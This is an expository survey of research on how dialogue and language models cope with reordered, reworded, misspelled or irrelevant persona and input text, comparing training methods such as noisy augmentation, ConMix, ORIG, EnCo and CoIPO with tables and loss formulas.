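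The overall quality of the replies stayed almost the same between shuffles. An automatic coherence score averaged 0.633 for GPT and 0.661 for GPT-2 with the standard TransferTransfo training, and varied by only about 0.001. This helps explain how order can affect individual replies but not the average, because it changes which fact a chatbot mentions more than how well the reply fits the conversation. Su and colleagues measured only entailment, so their results don't show whether order affects the number of contradictions.

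### Rewording and misspelling the persona

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested the 120 orders, changed the persona's wording instead. Their paper, *Persona-centric Metamorphic Relation guided Robustness Evaluation for Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling*, tested models that choose a reply from a list. Their method, metamorphic testing, compares a model's outputs before and after a change, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. The violation rate is the percentage of cases in which the model should have chosen the same reply but chose a different one.

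The results are for seven response rankers tested on Persona-Chat. The first results column is for BERT-CRA, which is based on BERT, and the second gives the range for all seven.

| Change | BERT-CRA | All seven rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Persona reworded | 20.4% | 20.2–33.6% |
| Persona replaced by the other speaker's | 38.3% | 38.3–48.4% |
| Two letters swapped in every persona word | 34.5% | 34.2–41.0% |
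| Two letters swapped in every word of the latest message | 34.8% | 33.2–43.4% |
| Letters swapped in both | 70.7% | 68.6–79.0% |

The noise is far heavier than in normal typing: it turns "love the music" into "lvoe teh muisc". Even so, BERT-CRA kept its choice in nearly two thirds of cases when the noise affected only the persona or only the message. If the two kinds of noise changed its choice independently, noise in both would change it in about 57% of cases. The actual rate was 70.7%, which suggests that the ranker uses either the persona or the message to compensate when the other is garbled.

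Results from a version of BERT-CRA that received the other speaker's persona support this explanation. Misspelling the latest message changed the model's choice of response in 56.6% of cases, and misspelling the persona as well raised the rate only to 58.4%. The other speaker's persona gives little information about what this speaker would reply, so the ranker had less to use when the message was misspelled.

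Some violations in the table are not faults. A persona chatbot has good reason to change its reply when its persona changes from an attorney to a homebody. A ranker that ignored the persona would have a violation rate of 0% on that test, so the test is closer to measuring whether a model uses the persona than whether it is robust.

The reworded personas, which came with the dataset, don't always keep the original facts. In one example, "My favorite food is pizza" became "I like to eat italian cuisine", "My favorite color is purple" became "I love grapes", and "I love to watch one tree hill" became "I am very into cinema". BERT-CRA originally chose the reply "I am watching one tree hill. That is my favorite show." The rewording removed the programme's name, which was the best reason to choose that reply. BERT-CRA then chose a poor one, about working part time as a doctor, although the character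 was a nurse.

Chen, Li and colleagues found that the share of correct choices fell much less than one might expect from the violation rates, because a ranker can also replace a wrong reply with another wrong one or with the right one.

They also conclude that models trained through prompts are more robust than models trained in the usual way, but their results are mixed. Prompt training recasts the task as one that BERT learned during its original training, such as filling in a missing word. On average, the prompt-trained models had lower violation rates than the others when the latest message contained noise, but higher rates on all three tests that changed only the persona. One prompt-trained model, based on DialogLM, had the highest rate of the seven models on each of those three tests.

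### Cheerful and gloomy characters

*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* uses larger language models to test whether a character's outlook affects how consistently a model can play it. A classifier labelled 2,691 of 6,126 persona sentences as clearly positive, 1,006 as clearly negative and the rest as neutral or weak. The researchers combined these sentences into positive, negative and mixed characters, leaving out contradictory combinations. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then wrote about 58,000 conversations between pairs of characters, including some with the original personas.

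The persona sentiment study supplements the C score with a contradiction ratio, which is the percentage of contradictions among all comparisons where an utterance either entails or contradicts a persona sentence. Averaged over the four models, the ratio was 8.0% for two positive characters, 12.9% for two negative ones and 14.1% for two original ones.

The C score alone would have hidden the difference for three of the four models. Ministral, for example, scored higher with negative characters (0.778) than with positive ones (0.595), even though its contradiction ratio was higher for the negative characters (9.9%, compared with 5.8%). It mentioned the negative characters' traits so often that the extra agreements outweighed the extra contradictions.

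Comparing a cheerful character with a gloomy one isn't a test of robustness in the usual sense, because their replies should differ. The checker may also account for some of the contradictions found with negative personas, which often contain words such as "not". If it mishandles those words, it would report contradictions that aren't there. Still, a developer who tests a chatbot only with cheerful characters could underestimate how often it will contradict other personas.

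### Sorting the persona sentences

The same study tested whether sorting the persona sentences by sentiment would help. For this test, it used versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 3 billion parameters, and each model played one character at a time. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random word choice can't explain the differences between sentence orders.

| Order of persona sentences | Llama, C score | Llama, contradictions | Qwen, C score | Qwen, contradictions |
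|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.609 | 7.92% | 0.557 | 10.45% |
| Most negative first | 0.610 | 7.97% | 0.557 | 10.45% |
| Most positive first | 0.597 | 8.09% | 0.535 | 10.99% |
| Neutral first, strongest feelings last | 0.617 | 7.39% | 0.570 | 10.07% |

The last order gave the best results for both models, but the gains over the original order were small. Writing the conversation one turn at a time made a much larger difference for Llama than any reordering. When Llama wrote both parts in a single pass, its C score was 0.371 and its contradiction ratio was 15.0%.

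The comparison between Qwen's original and sorted orders may not isolate the effect of order. Its conversations averaged 383 words with the original order but only 256 to 266 with the three sorted ones. Reordering a few sentences is unlikely to shorten a conversation by a third, so something else may also have changed. The first two rows for Qwen are identical despite the difference in length, possibly because of a copying error. The three sorted orders are easier to compare with each other, and their C scores range from 0.535 to 0.570.

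These differences of a few per cent aren't directly comparable with the 83.2% for BART, which comes from choosing the best and worst order separately for each conversation. A single sorting rule applied to every persona will help some conversations and harm others.

The idea of sorting came from *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which used records of users' earlier writing instead of invented characters. It found that records near the start of the input had more influence. Its main model was Flan-T5-base, a small model that reads its input in both directions. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the end of the persona had more influence on GPT, so a developer can't assume that putting the most important fact first will work for every model.

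Newer persona studies often keep the order fixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives language models descriptions of real survey respondents that list 31 attributes in the same order each time, with personal values last. It acknowledges that this order may partly explain the results. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compares character profiles on other properties, such as how well known the character is, whether the character is moral and whether the profile has a fixed structure. The effect of persona order on the strongest current models is therefore still largely unmeasured.

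### Too much persona

Adding one irrelevant sentence can have a large effect. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, different parts of the same persona. Only some of the users' messages shared a topic with the persona. If a user asks about hobbies and the persona mentions only a job and a pet, the chatbot should usually just talk about hobbies.

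The table gives the averages for the four models on Persona-Chat, with BLEU on the usual scale of 100.

| Persona sentences supplied | C score, related message | BLEU, related message | C score, unrelated message | BLEU, unrelated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 4.4 | 0.112 | 4.3 |
| Only those on the message's topic | 0.622 | 4.6 | – | – |
| The same, plus one on another topic | 0.754 | 4.5 | 0.517 | 4.3 |
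| All | 0.868 | 4.5 | 0.919 | 4.2 |

For unrelated messages, the third row gives the results when the model received a single sentence on another topic. That sentence raised the C score from 0.112 to 0.517, so the models often worked it into their replies. With the full persona, the C score was higher for unrelated messages than for related ones. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (Madotto et al., 2019), which introduced the C score, reported an average of only 0.33 for human replies, though with a different checker. Shin and colleagues suggest that language models treat persona sentences as instructions to follow, when they should use them only where they fit.

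BLEU hardly changed in any of these conditions, so it can fail to reflect a large change in how a chatbot uses its persona. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about consistency from the 120-order test.

The C score has the opposite problem, since it rewards a model for mentioning its persona at every opportunity. Shin and colleagues also used an existing measure of overuse, but models with no persona still scored 0.60 to 0.67 on it, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for models with the full persona. They propose a new score that compares the persona topics in the reply with those in the user's message. It combines the results for related and unrelated messages so that a model can't score well by always using its persona or by never using it. A perfect match would score 1, and Llama 3.1 with the full persona scored 0.049.

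Irrelevant persona details can also affect tasks that don't involve playing a character. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested prompts that assign a language model a persona, such as an expert, before giving it a task. Adding irrelevant attributes such as names or colours often lowered performance, even for the largest models in the study.

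## Training models to withstand noise

Training a model on noisy copies of its training examples often restores much of the performance it loses to noise, usually with little loss on clean text. Several research groups have also added loss terms that push the model to produce similar results for clean and noisy inputs, but the gains have been less consistent. Training on one kind of noise protects against some related kinds but rarely against very different ones.

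### A common formula

Let $x$ be a training input, $y$ its right answer and $\tilde{x}$ a perturbed copy of $x$. Many robust training methods adjust the model to reduce a loss of this form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The task loss is the usual training error, typically $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. $D$ is the distance between the model's results for the two versions. These results, $f$, can be internal vectors, raw scores (logits) or final probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary training.

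Plain data augmentation gives the perturbed copy the same label as the original and adds its task loss:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Augmentation follows the common formula, with the correct label in place of the clean result $f(x)$. If a distribution puts all its probability on $y$, its KL divergence from the model's prediction for $\tilde{x}$ is $1 \times \log(1 / p(y \mid \tilde{x}))$, which is the added term. Augmentation pulls the noisy prediction towards the label, while the other methods pull the clean and noisy results towards each other. With those methods, if a model mistakes both the clean and noisy versions of a booking for a cancellation, the distance between its predictions can be zero, and only the task loss corrects the mistake.

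Logit pairing uses the distance between raw scores. Sengupta and colleagues applied it to intent scores $I$ and slot scores $S$, averaged over the $K_I$ pairs of messages and $K_S$ pairs of slot values in a batch:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{K_I}\sum \lVert I(x) - I(\tilde{x}) \rVert + \frac{1}{K_S}\sum \lVert S(x) - S(\tilde{x}) \rVert$$

Suppose a model scores "book" 4 and "cancel" 1 for a clean message, but 3 and 2 for the misspelled copy. The distance between the two pairs of scores is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.41, and training reduces it towards zero.

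### Contrastive learning and ConMix

A model could make every distance zero by giving all inputs the same vector. The task loss discourages this, and contrastive learning does so more directly by also pushing unrelated examples apart.

DialAug, the method that Poddar and colleagues designed for response rankers, combines augmentation with a contrastive term. The ranker learns to choose the true reply for both the original conversation and a perturbed copy, with the other replies in the training batch as wrong candidates. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$ from the same example (the conversation, its copy or its reply), the contrastive term is:

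$$\ell(a, b) = -\log \frac{\exp(a \cdot b / \tau)}{\sum_{n} \exp(a \cdot n / \tau)}$$

Here $n$ runs over the vectors of the other examples in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss weights the closest ones. The total loss is the ranking loss plus 0.5 times the contrastive loss. A small network transforms the vectors before the comparison, but the finished ranker doesn't use it and runs about as fast as an ordinary bi-encoder.

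DialAug can use any kind of perturbation. ConMix, the one that Poddar and colleagues propose, replaces some words of a conversation $C_i$ with the words in the same positions of another conversation $C_j$ from the batch:

$$C_i' = m \circ C_i + (1 - m) \circ C_j$$

The mask $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $\circ$ multiplies position by position, so a 1 keeps the original word and a 0 replaces it. Each position has a 70% chance of a 1. In this made-up example, each word counts as one token:

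| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_i$ | book | a | flight | from | San | Jose | to | NYC |
| $C_j$ | my | sound | stopped | working | after | the | last | upgrade |
| $m$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C_i'$ | book | sound | flight | from | San | Jose | last | NYC |

The right reply to the mixed message is still "What day are you leaving?" The reply to $C_j$, "Which sound card do you have?", is wrong but now harder to reject because the mixed message contains "sound". If the ranker scores the two replies 2 and 1, the ranking loss is $-\log(e^2 / (e^2 + e^1))$, or 0.31. If the stray word raises the wrong reply's score to 2, the loss is 0.69, and training corrects the model more strongly. ConMix draws a new mask and a new partner conversation in every pass through the data, so the ranker trains on many versions of each conversation.

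### Shuffled personas and edited facts

ORIG, by Chen and colleagues, treats the order of persona sentences as the perturbation. It starts from a strict requirement that the model give a reply $r$ the same probabilities whether it reads the persona $P$ or a shuffled copy $\hat{P}$. Training can't enforce this exactly, so ORIG turns the requirement into a penalty with weight $\gamma$:

$$L = -\log P(r \mid C, P) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(r \mid C, P) \,\|\, P(r \mid C, \hat{P})\big)$$

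This is the common formula with KL divergence as the distance.

EnCo, by Wang and colleagues, creates two kinds of copies of training examples for chatbots that write replies from facts. Positive copies keep the meaning. To make them, a program paraphrases the conversation without changing the names and leaves out up to 15% of the facts. Negative copies change the meaning by editing names. Each name has a 30% chance of being changed, usually to another name of the same type.

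For "Who directed Titanic?", a positive copy might be "Who was the director of Titanic?" and a negative copy might be "Who directed Jaws?" For the negative copy, EnCo also replaces Titanic with Jaws in the stored fact, which becomes (Jaws, director, James Cameron). Otherwise the model could identify negative copies from the mismatch between the conversation and the facts alone.

If $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the vectors for the original, a positive copy and a negative copy, the loss is:

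$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x) + \sum_{x^+} L_{\text{task}}(x^+) - \alpha \sum_{x^+}\sum_{x^-} \log \frac{e^{h \cdot h^+}}{e^{h \cdot h^+} + e^{h \cdot h^-}}$$

The model learns to write the original reply for the positive copies, but for the negative ones it learns only to keep their vectors away from the original's. The negative copies work like the "Should-Change" edits that Niu and Bansal used to detect over-stability, so EnCo trains the model not to ignore changes as well as not to overreact to them.

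### Results for intents and slots

Sengupta and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on misspellings. One continued its general pre-training on books and Wikipedia with 5% misspellings, and the other added 20% misspellings to the data for the labelling task. The table gives slot F1.

| Training | ATIS, clean | ATIS, misspelled | SNIPS, clean | SNIPS, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 95.6 | 86.5 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
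| Noisy pre-training | 95.6 | 86.8 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy task training | 95.5 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| Both | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 |

Noisy task training recovered 8.1 of the 9.1 points lost on ATIS and barely lowered performance on clean text. A program generated the training errors from typing patterns, while people made the test errors, so the training also worked on misspellings from a different source. Noisy pre-training helped little, but it lasted only 9,500 steps and used a lower error rate, so a longer run might help more.

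Subword sampling sometimes splits a correctly spelled word into unusual pieces during training, so the model learns to work with fragments without needing invented misspellings. For example, "fly" stays whole two thirds of the time and otherwise becomes "f" and "ly", or "f", "l" and "y". On ATIS, this raised slot F1 on misspelled messages from 86.5 to 92.7 but lowered it on clean messages from 94.5 to 92.8. Across all noisy tests, it helped on ATIS and hurt on SNIPS, where the average slot score fell by 3.3 points. SNIPS contains far more distinct names and titles, which may be harder to learn if the way they are split keeps changing.

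Sengupta and colleagues got their best single model by training on a mixture of all the noise types, in proportions tuned on separate data. They report average gains of 10.8 points in intent accuracy and 15 in slot F1. Most of these gains come from messages in capitals, where slot F1 rose from 22.7 to 94.9 on ATIS and from 5.0 to 90.4 on SNIPS. On the other noisy test sets, the gains average about 3 points for both intents and slots. Training on the mixture was also slower and lowered slot F1 on clean SNIPS messages from 97.0 to 95.8.

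Liu, Takanobu and colleagues retrained their models on equal numbers of clean and noisy messages, with the noisy ones split evenly among LAUG's four noise types. The table shows BERT's F1 on MultiWOZ and how much of the F1 lost to noise was recovered by retraining.

| Test messages | Original training | With noisy messages | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 93.32 | – |
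| Word changes | 90.96 | 92.23 | 52% |
| Paraphrases | 88.51 | 89.45 | 19% |
| Disfluency | 85.98 | 92.71 | 91% |
| Speech recognition errors | 82.35 | 89.86 | 68% |
| Real spoken requests | 65.22 | 69.12 | 14% |

The figure for disfluency is probably high because the noise was predictable. The same program inserted self-corrections such as "sorry, I mean" into the training and test messages, so BERT could learn the pattern. Real requests varied more. After retraining, BERT's errors involving features of speech fell from 14 to 11 and those involving noise from 12 to 10, but errors involving unfamiliar wording fell only from 21 to 20. The 14% also understates the protection against noise, since noise caused only part of the original loss.

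Adding noisy messages to the training data raised BERT's scores only until there were half as many noisy messages as original ones. GPT-2's scores kept rising until there were four times as many.

Training on noise prepares models less well for the slot-filling test that Liu, Wang and colleagues built from crowdworkers' messages. Adding random character errors to the training data raised BERT's F1 on typos from 67.6 to 78.0, still 18 points below its clean score, and lowered its average F1 on paraphrased, wordy and shortened messages from 87.5 to 86.9. Training with randomly inserted words didn't help a smaller network on wordy messages. Random insertions don't resemble the whole phrases that people add with a purpose when they ramble.

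*DemoNSF* (Dong, Hui and colleagues, 2023) did better on the same kinds of noise by training the text-generating model T5 on three extra tasks: restoring misspelled messages, filling in hidden slot values and detecting noisy messages. The model also received similar noisy examples with each message. F1 on typos rose from 62.4 to 76.6, and the average over five kinds of noise rose from 79.6 to 85.2.

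Dong and colleagues also gave ChatGPT noisy examples without training it. On messages with typos, its F1 was 65.5 with no examples, 65.0 with clean examples and 73.0 with noisy ones. The noisy examples lowered its F1 on clean messages from 71.4 to 68.2, but a mix of clean and noisy examples raised it to 76.9.

### Results for rankers and search

The table compares the ordinary ranker of Poddar and colleagues with one trained with ConMix and the contrastive term. The scores are Recall@1.

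| Test conversations | Ubuntu V2, ordinary | Ubuntu V2, ConMix | Ubuntu DSTC7, ordinary | Ubuntu DSTC7, ConMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.8 | 83.6 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Typos | 80.8 | 82.1 | 48.0 | 54.5 |
| Synonyms | 79.6 | 81.2 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Words reordered | 79.6 | 81.3 | 47.9 | 54.1 |
| Words deleted | 69.6 | 73.1 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Early turns truncated | 69.0 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 44.0 |

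On Ubuntu V2, much of the improvement on typos comes from a better ranker overall. Recall@1 rose by 1.3 points on text with typos and by 0.8 on clean text, so the loss from typos shrank only from 2.0 to 1.5 points. The gain in robustness is much larger on Ubuntu DSTC7, where the loss fell from 8.7 to 3.2 points.

ConMix did not improve results on truncated conversations in Ubuntu V2, although training on truncated conversations helped somewhat. ConMix keeps a conversation's length and turn structure, so the ranker isn't trained on conversations that start in the middle. On Ubuntu DSTC7, ConMix lowered the score on conversations with deleted words, while training on deletions raised it to 54.6. The drop conflicts with Poddar and colleagues' description of ConMix as consistently robust.

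ConMix runs quickly because a graphics processor can mix a whole batch at once. On Taskmaster, training was 1.2 times as fast as with replacement words drawn from the full vocabulary, saving 1.5 hours over 20 passes through the data.

Typo training brings larger gains in document search, where typos do more damage. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, trained BERT-based retrievers with up to 40 misspelled copies of each question. Their best version treats all the copies as correct matches for the right passage and adds a KL-divergence term that pulls the scores for a misspelled question towards those for the clean one.

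On MS MARCO questions with artificial typos, this version raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.140 to 0.261. On clean questions, the score barely changed, from 0.331 to 0.335. On 60 real misspelled questions, the ranking score nDCG@10 rose from 0.264 to 0.426, compared with 0.687 when people had corrected the spelling. Training with one misspelled copy per question worked almost as well as training with 40, scoring 0.251 on MS MARCO compared with 0.261.

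### Results for written replies

ORIG made the replies depend less on persona order, mostly by bringing the best and worst results closer together. The table gives BLEU-1.

| Model | Average over random orders | Best order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.78 | 16.79 | 11.85 |
| GPT-2 with ORIG | 14.93 | 14.95 | 14.25 |
| BART | 15.01 | 28.17 | 4.73 |
| BART with ORIG | 15.18 | 26.44 | 5.80 |

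Chen and colleagues explain that the KL term pulls the results for two orders together without favouring the better one. Results for a good order can therefore get worse as those for a bad one improve. The average matters more to someone using the chatbot, and it rose by less than 0.2 points.

Persona consistency hardly changed. BART's C score rose from 0.443 to 0.446. Human ratings of consistency, on a scale from 0 to 2, stayed at 1.719 for GPT-2 and rose from 1.438 to 1.457 for BART. GPT-2's replies improved more in fluency, which rose from 1.53 to 1.73, and in fit with the conversation, which rose from 1.28 to 1.51.

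ORIG processes each training example with two persona orders, which increases the computation needed for training. Chen and colleagues compare it only with ordinary training, not with plain augmentation on shuffled personas, so it is unclear whether the KL term is necessary.

EnCo's replies scored higher than those of its baseline, BART with facts, on every noisy test of film conversations. EnCo also scored higher on clean text, so the drop from the clean score is a better measure of robustness than the noisy score itself. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, with the drop in brackets.

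| Test input | BART with facts | EnCo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.91 | 40.10 |
| Words deleted | 34.10 (4.81) | 36.03 (4.07) |
| Words replaced at random | 32.37 (6.54) | 34.49 (5.61) |
| Nouns replaced by synonyms | 33.50 (5.41) | 35.49 (4.61) |
| Earlier messages deleted | 34.03 (4.88) | 35.10 (5.00) |
| Conversation paraphrased | 33.29 (5.62) | 35.33 (4.77) |
| Noise written by ChatGPT | 31.58 (7.33) | 34.07 (6.03) |
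| Entities deleted from the facts | 32.91 (6.00) | 37.42 (2.68) |
| Entities in the facts replaced | 31.77 (7.14) | 36.11 (3.99) |

EnCo lost about as much as the baseline when earlier messages were missing. It never deletes messages during training, so this result resembles ConMix's failure on truncated conversations. It is more surprising that EnCo improved only slightly on paraphrases, because the same program paraphrased both the training and test conversations.

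Damaged facts did much less harm with EnCo. When entities were missing, EnCo scored 37.42, which is higher than BART's 36.54 on clean conversations without any facts, while the baseline scored below 36.54. The result for replaced entities is harder to interpret, because a smaller loss could mean either that EnCo detects false facts or that it relies less on the facts in general.

EnCo also has drawbacks. Each training example needs five positive and five negative copies, and the paraphrasing program needed 6.5 million separate training pairs. On clean film conversations, EnCo was worse than the baseline at predicting the human reply word by word (perplexity rose from 3.86 to 5.57), although the replies it generated overlapped more with the human ones.

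### How much the extra terms add

The evidence on whether a distance or contrastive term improves on plain augmentation is mixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network without BERT on random character errors in three ways. Its F1 on typos was 64.3 without this training, 76.3 with plain augmentation, 73.7 with a KL term on the raw scores and 71.9 with a term for the distance between internal vectors. On paraphrases, the three methods ranked in the opposite order, scoring 87.8, 89.0 and 89.2 respectively. The researchers gave all the terms the same weight and suggest that tuning the weights could improve the KL and vector-distance methods.

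When Sengupta and colleagues added logit pairing to a model that already used mixed noise and subword sampling, the average slot gain fell from 13.7 to 13.3 points on ATIS and from 14.5 to 13.8 on SNIPS. Adding the contrastive term to the ConMix ranker changed Recall@1 on clean text by −0.3 to +1.2 points, depending on the dataset.

The term mattered more in EnCo and in search. Removing EnCo's contrastive term lowered BLEU-1 from 39.39 to 36.02 on clean conversations about music, but there is no such comparison for noisy conversations. The best retriever scored 0.261 on misspelled questions, while a version also trained on misspelled questions but without the KL term scored 0.213.

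The difference may depend on how much information the correct answer provides. An intent label already specifies the whole output for a misspelled message, so matching the prediction for the clean message adds little. A search question usually has one passage marked as correct, so the model can learn more by matching the scores for the clean question, which also indicate which other passages are close.

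### Does protection carry over to other noise?

Three studies differ on whether training on one kind of noise protects against others, though their scores conflict less than their conclusions. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that it often does, except for capitals. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues found that the four kinds of noise they tested were nearly independent, and Poddar and colleagues write that training on most perturbations gives poor protection against different ones.

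In the table, "other noise" is the score after training only on the noise in the first column. "Same noise" is the score when the training data included the noise in the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untreated | Other noise | Same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Paraphrases (ATIS, intent accuracy) | 77.8 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Misspellings | Abbreviations (ATIS, slot F1) | 78.0 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
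| Misspellings | Capitals (ATIS, slot F1) | 22.7 | 50.1 | 94.9 |
| Misspellings | Capitals (SNIPS, slot F1) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 90.2 |
| LAUG's other three types | Speech recognition errors (BERT, F1) | 82.4 | 83.5 | 89.9 |
| LAUG's other three types | Disfluency (BERT, F1) | 86.0 | 85.2 | 92.7 |
| Deleted words | Reordered words (Taskmaster, Recall@1) | 76.5 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| Deleted words | Truncation (Taskmaster, Recall@1) | 76.5 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

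Training a model on one kind of noise also protects it against another kind when both cause the same problem. For example, misspellings and abbreviations both break words into unfamiliar tokens, and synonyms and paraphrases both remove the single words, such as "flight", that BERT had linked to an intent. Training on paraphrases raised ATIS slot F1 on messages with added punctuation from 87.8 to 93.1, because the translation program that made the paraphrases often inserted punctuation.

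LAUG's types of noise have less in common. Learning to handle "sorry, I mean Cambridge" doesn't help a model recognise "lester" as a place, or vice versa. Word changes and paraphrases are an exception because both alter wording, but training on one didn't protect against the other. BERT had lost only 2 to 5 points to them, compared with about 20 to synonyms and paraphrases on ATIS, so there was less to recover. Training on synonyms also couldn't improve intent accuracy on SNIPS paraphrases much, because the model already scored 98.5% without it.

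Poddar and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion than their scores support. They cite training on deleted words as an example of poor protection against reordering, but on Taskmaster it achieved three quarters of the gain from training on reordered words. That protection is poor only in comparison with the ranker trained specifically on reordering. Their conclusion does hold for truncation on Taskmaster, where training on deleted, reordered or randomly replaced words didn't help.

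Sengupta and colleagues may overstate the effect. They note that training on the same noise as the test gave the best score in only 5 of 26 cases, but many of the best-scoring models had trained on mixtures that included that noise, so the count isn't evidence that other noise gives better protection. Their results for capitals also vary more than the stated exception suggests, with a large gain on ATIS and none on SNIPS.

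Abbreviations generated for training can also differ from the ones that users type. The program that abbreviated training messages produced 40% of the abbreviations that people used in the ATIS test and 74% of those in the SNIPS test. Training on its output raised intent accuracy on abbreviated ATIS messages only from 85.5% to 88.2%.

### Correcting the text first

A developer can repair the text before the model reads it instead of retraining the model. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach by asking Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the smaller Flan-T5 Large to correct their own corrupted instructions, such as "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text". A search program corrupted the instructions by choosing the edits that reduced accuracy most on three labelling tasks.

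The table gives the relative drop in accuracy. The last column is the average reduction in that drop, so higher is better.

| Method | Drop from character edits | Drop from word replacements | Reduction in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Choosing more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Majority vote over several rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training on internal distance | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
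| One correction | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Up to five corrections | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Up to five, by a model trained to correct | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Asking once for a correction removed most of the damage from character edits. Replaced words were harder to correct because the result can be a fluent instruction with a different meaning, such as "Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment". Training on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts helped with replaced words. Training on internal distance, using the common formula's distance term without a task loss, was less effective than simply asking for a correction.

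These results apply to a fixed instruction, which a developer can correct and check once and then use for thousands of messages. Users' messages are all different, so correcting them adds a step to every reply, and nobody checks the corrections.

Evidence on correcting users' text is mixed. Ingels's calculation for a simple parser showed a clear benefit, but it assumed perfect corrections. In the search test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, correction made the answers worse because the model also changed unusual wording that was correct. Similarly, a corrector that changes a rare surname to a common one can make a booking fail when the original spelling would have worked.

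In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to separate correction tools, which they say add overhead and can pass their own errors on to the model. They argue that it is better to train the model to handle noisy prompts itself.

### Newer methods for prompted models

CoIPO, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, compares a noisy prompt $P'$ with its clean version $P$ and with an unrelated prompt $Q$. For each token $t$ of the right answer, it compares the probabilities that the model gives after each prompt:

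$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(P') \,\|\, p_t(P)\big) - \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(P') \,\|\, p_t(Q)\big)$$

If $P'$ is "clasify this review", training pulls its results towards those for "classify this review" and away from those for an unrelated prompt, such as a translation request. This resembles EnCo's use of positive and negative copies. But the published formula has no separate task loss and no limit on how far the model can push the unrelated results away.

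Yang and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Qwen2.5, on clean and noisy prompts from 25 collections of tasks. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.64% over CoIN, the strongest previous method that builds robustness into the model. The largest gain was 4.18%, on prompts with replaced words.

Adding noisy prompts to the training data is less reliable for large language models than for BERT. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 52 tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues. They found no consistent improvement from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, even with varied prompts. They mainly changed the format of prompts, so the result may not apply to typos.

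Zhou and colleagues propose a much smaller change. They found that noise often shifts a model's scores in one direction on average, rather than scattering them evenly around the clean score. If $M(x)$ is the score for an input and $\delta$ is random noise, the average shift is:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[M(x + \delta) - M(x)\big]$$

Their simplest correction subtracts a constant $b$ from every score, so that $M^*(x) = M(x) - b$. Choosing $b$ requires clean and noisy copies of some inputs, but not the correct answers for them.

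Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and it scores one question 0.6 and another −0.8. If typos lower both scores by 0.7, to −0.1 and −1.5, the first answer changes to "no". Adding 0.7 to both restores the original scores. But if typos lower the first score to −0.1 and raise the second to 0.1, both answers are wrong, and adding the same number to both scores can't correct them both. Zhou and colleagues observed both situations in their experiments, as well as tasks where noise improved the results.

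The tests covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on labelling tasks, using keyboard typos, invisible characters and format changes. Adding the constant also changes the scores of clean inputs. In the made-up example, it would raise the clean scores from 0.6 and −0.8 to 1.3 and −0.1, and a clean question that scored −0.5 would get the wrong answer. A developer therefore has to check the correction on clean text too.
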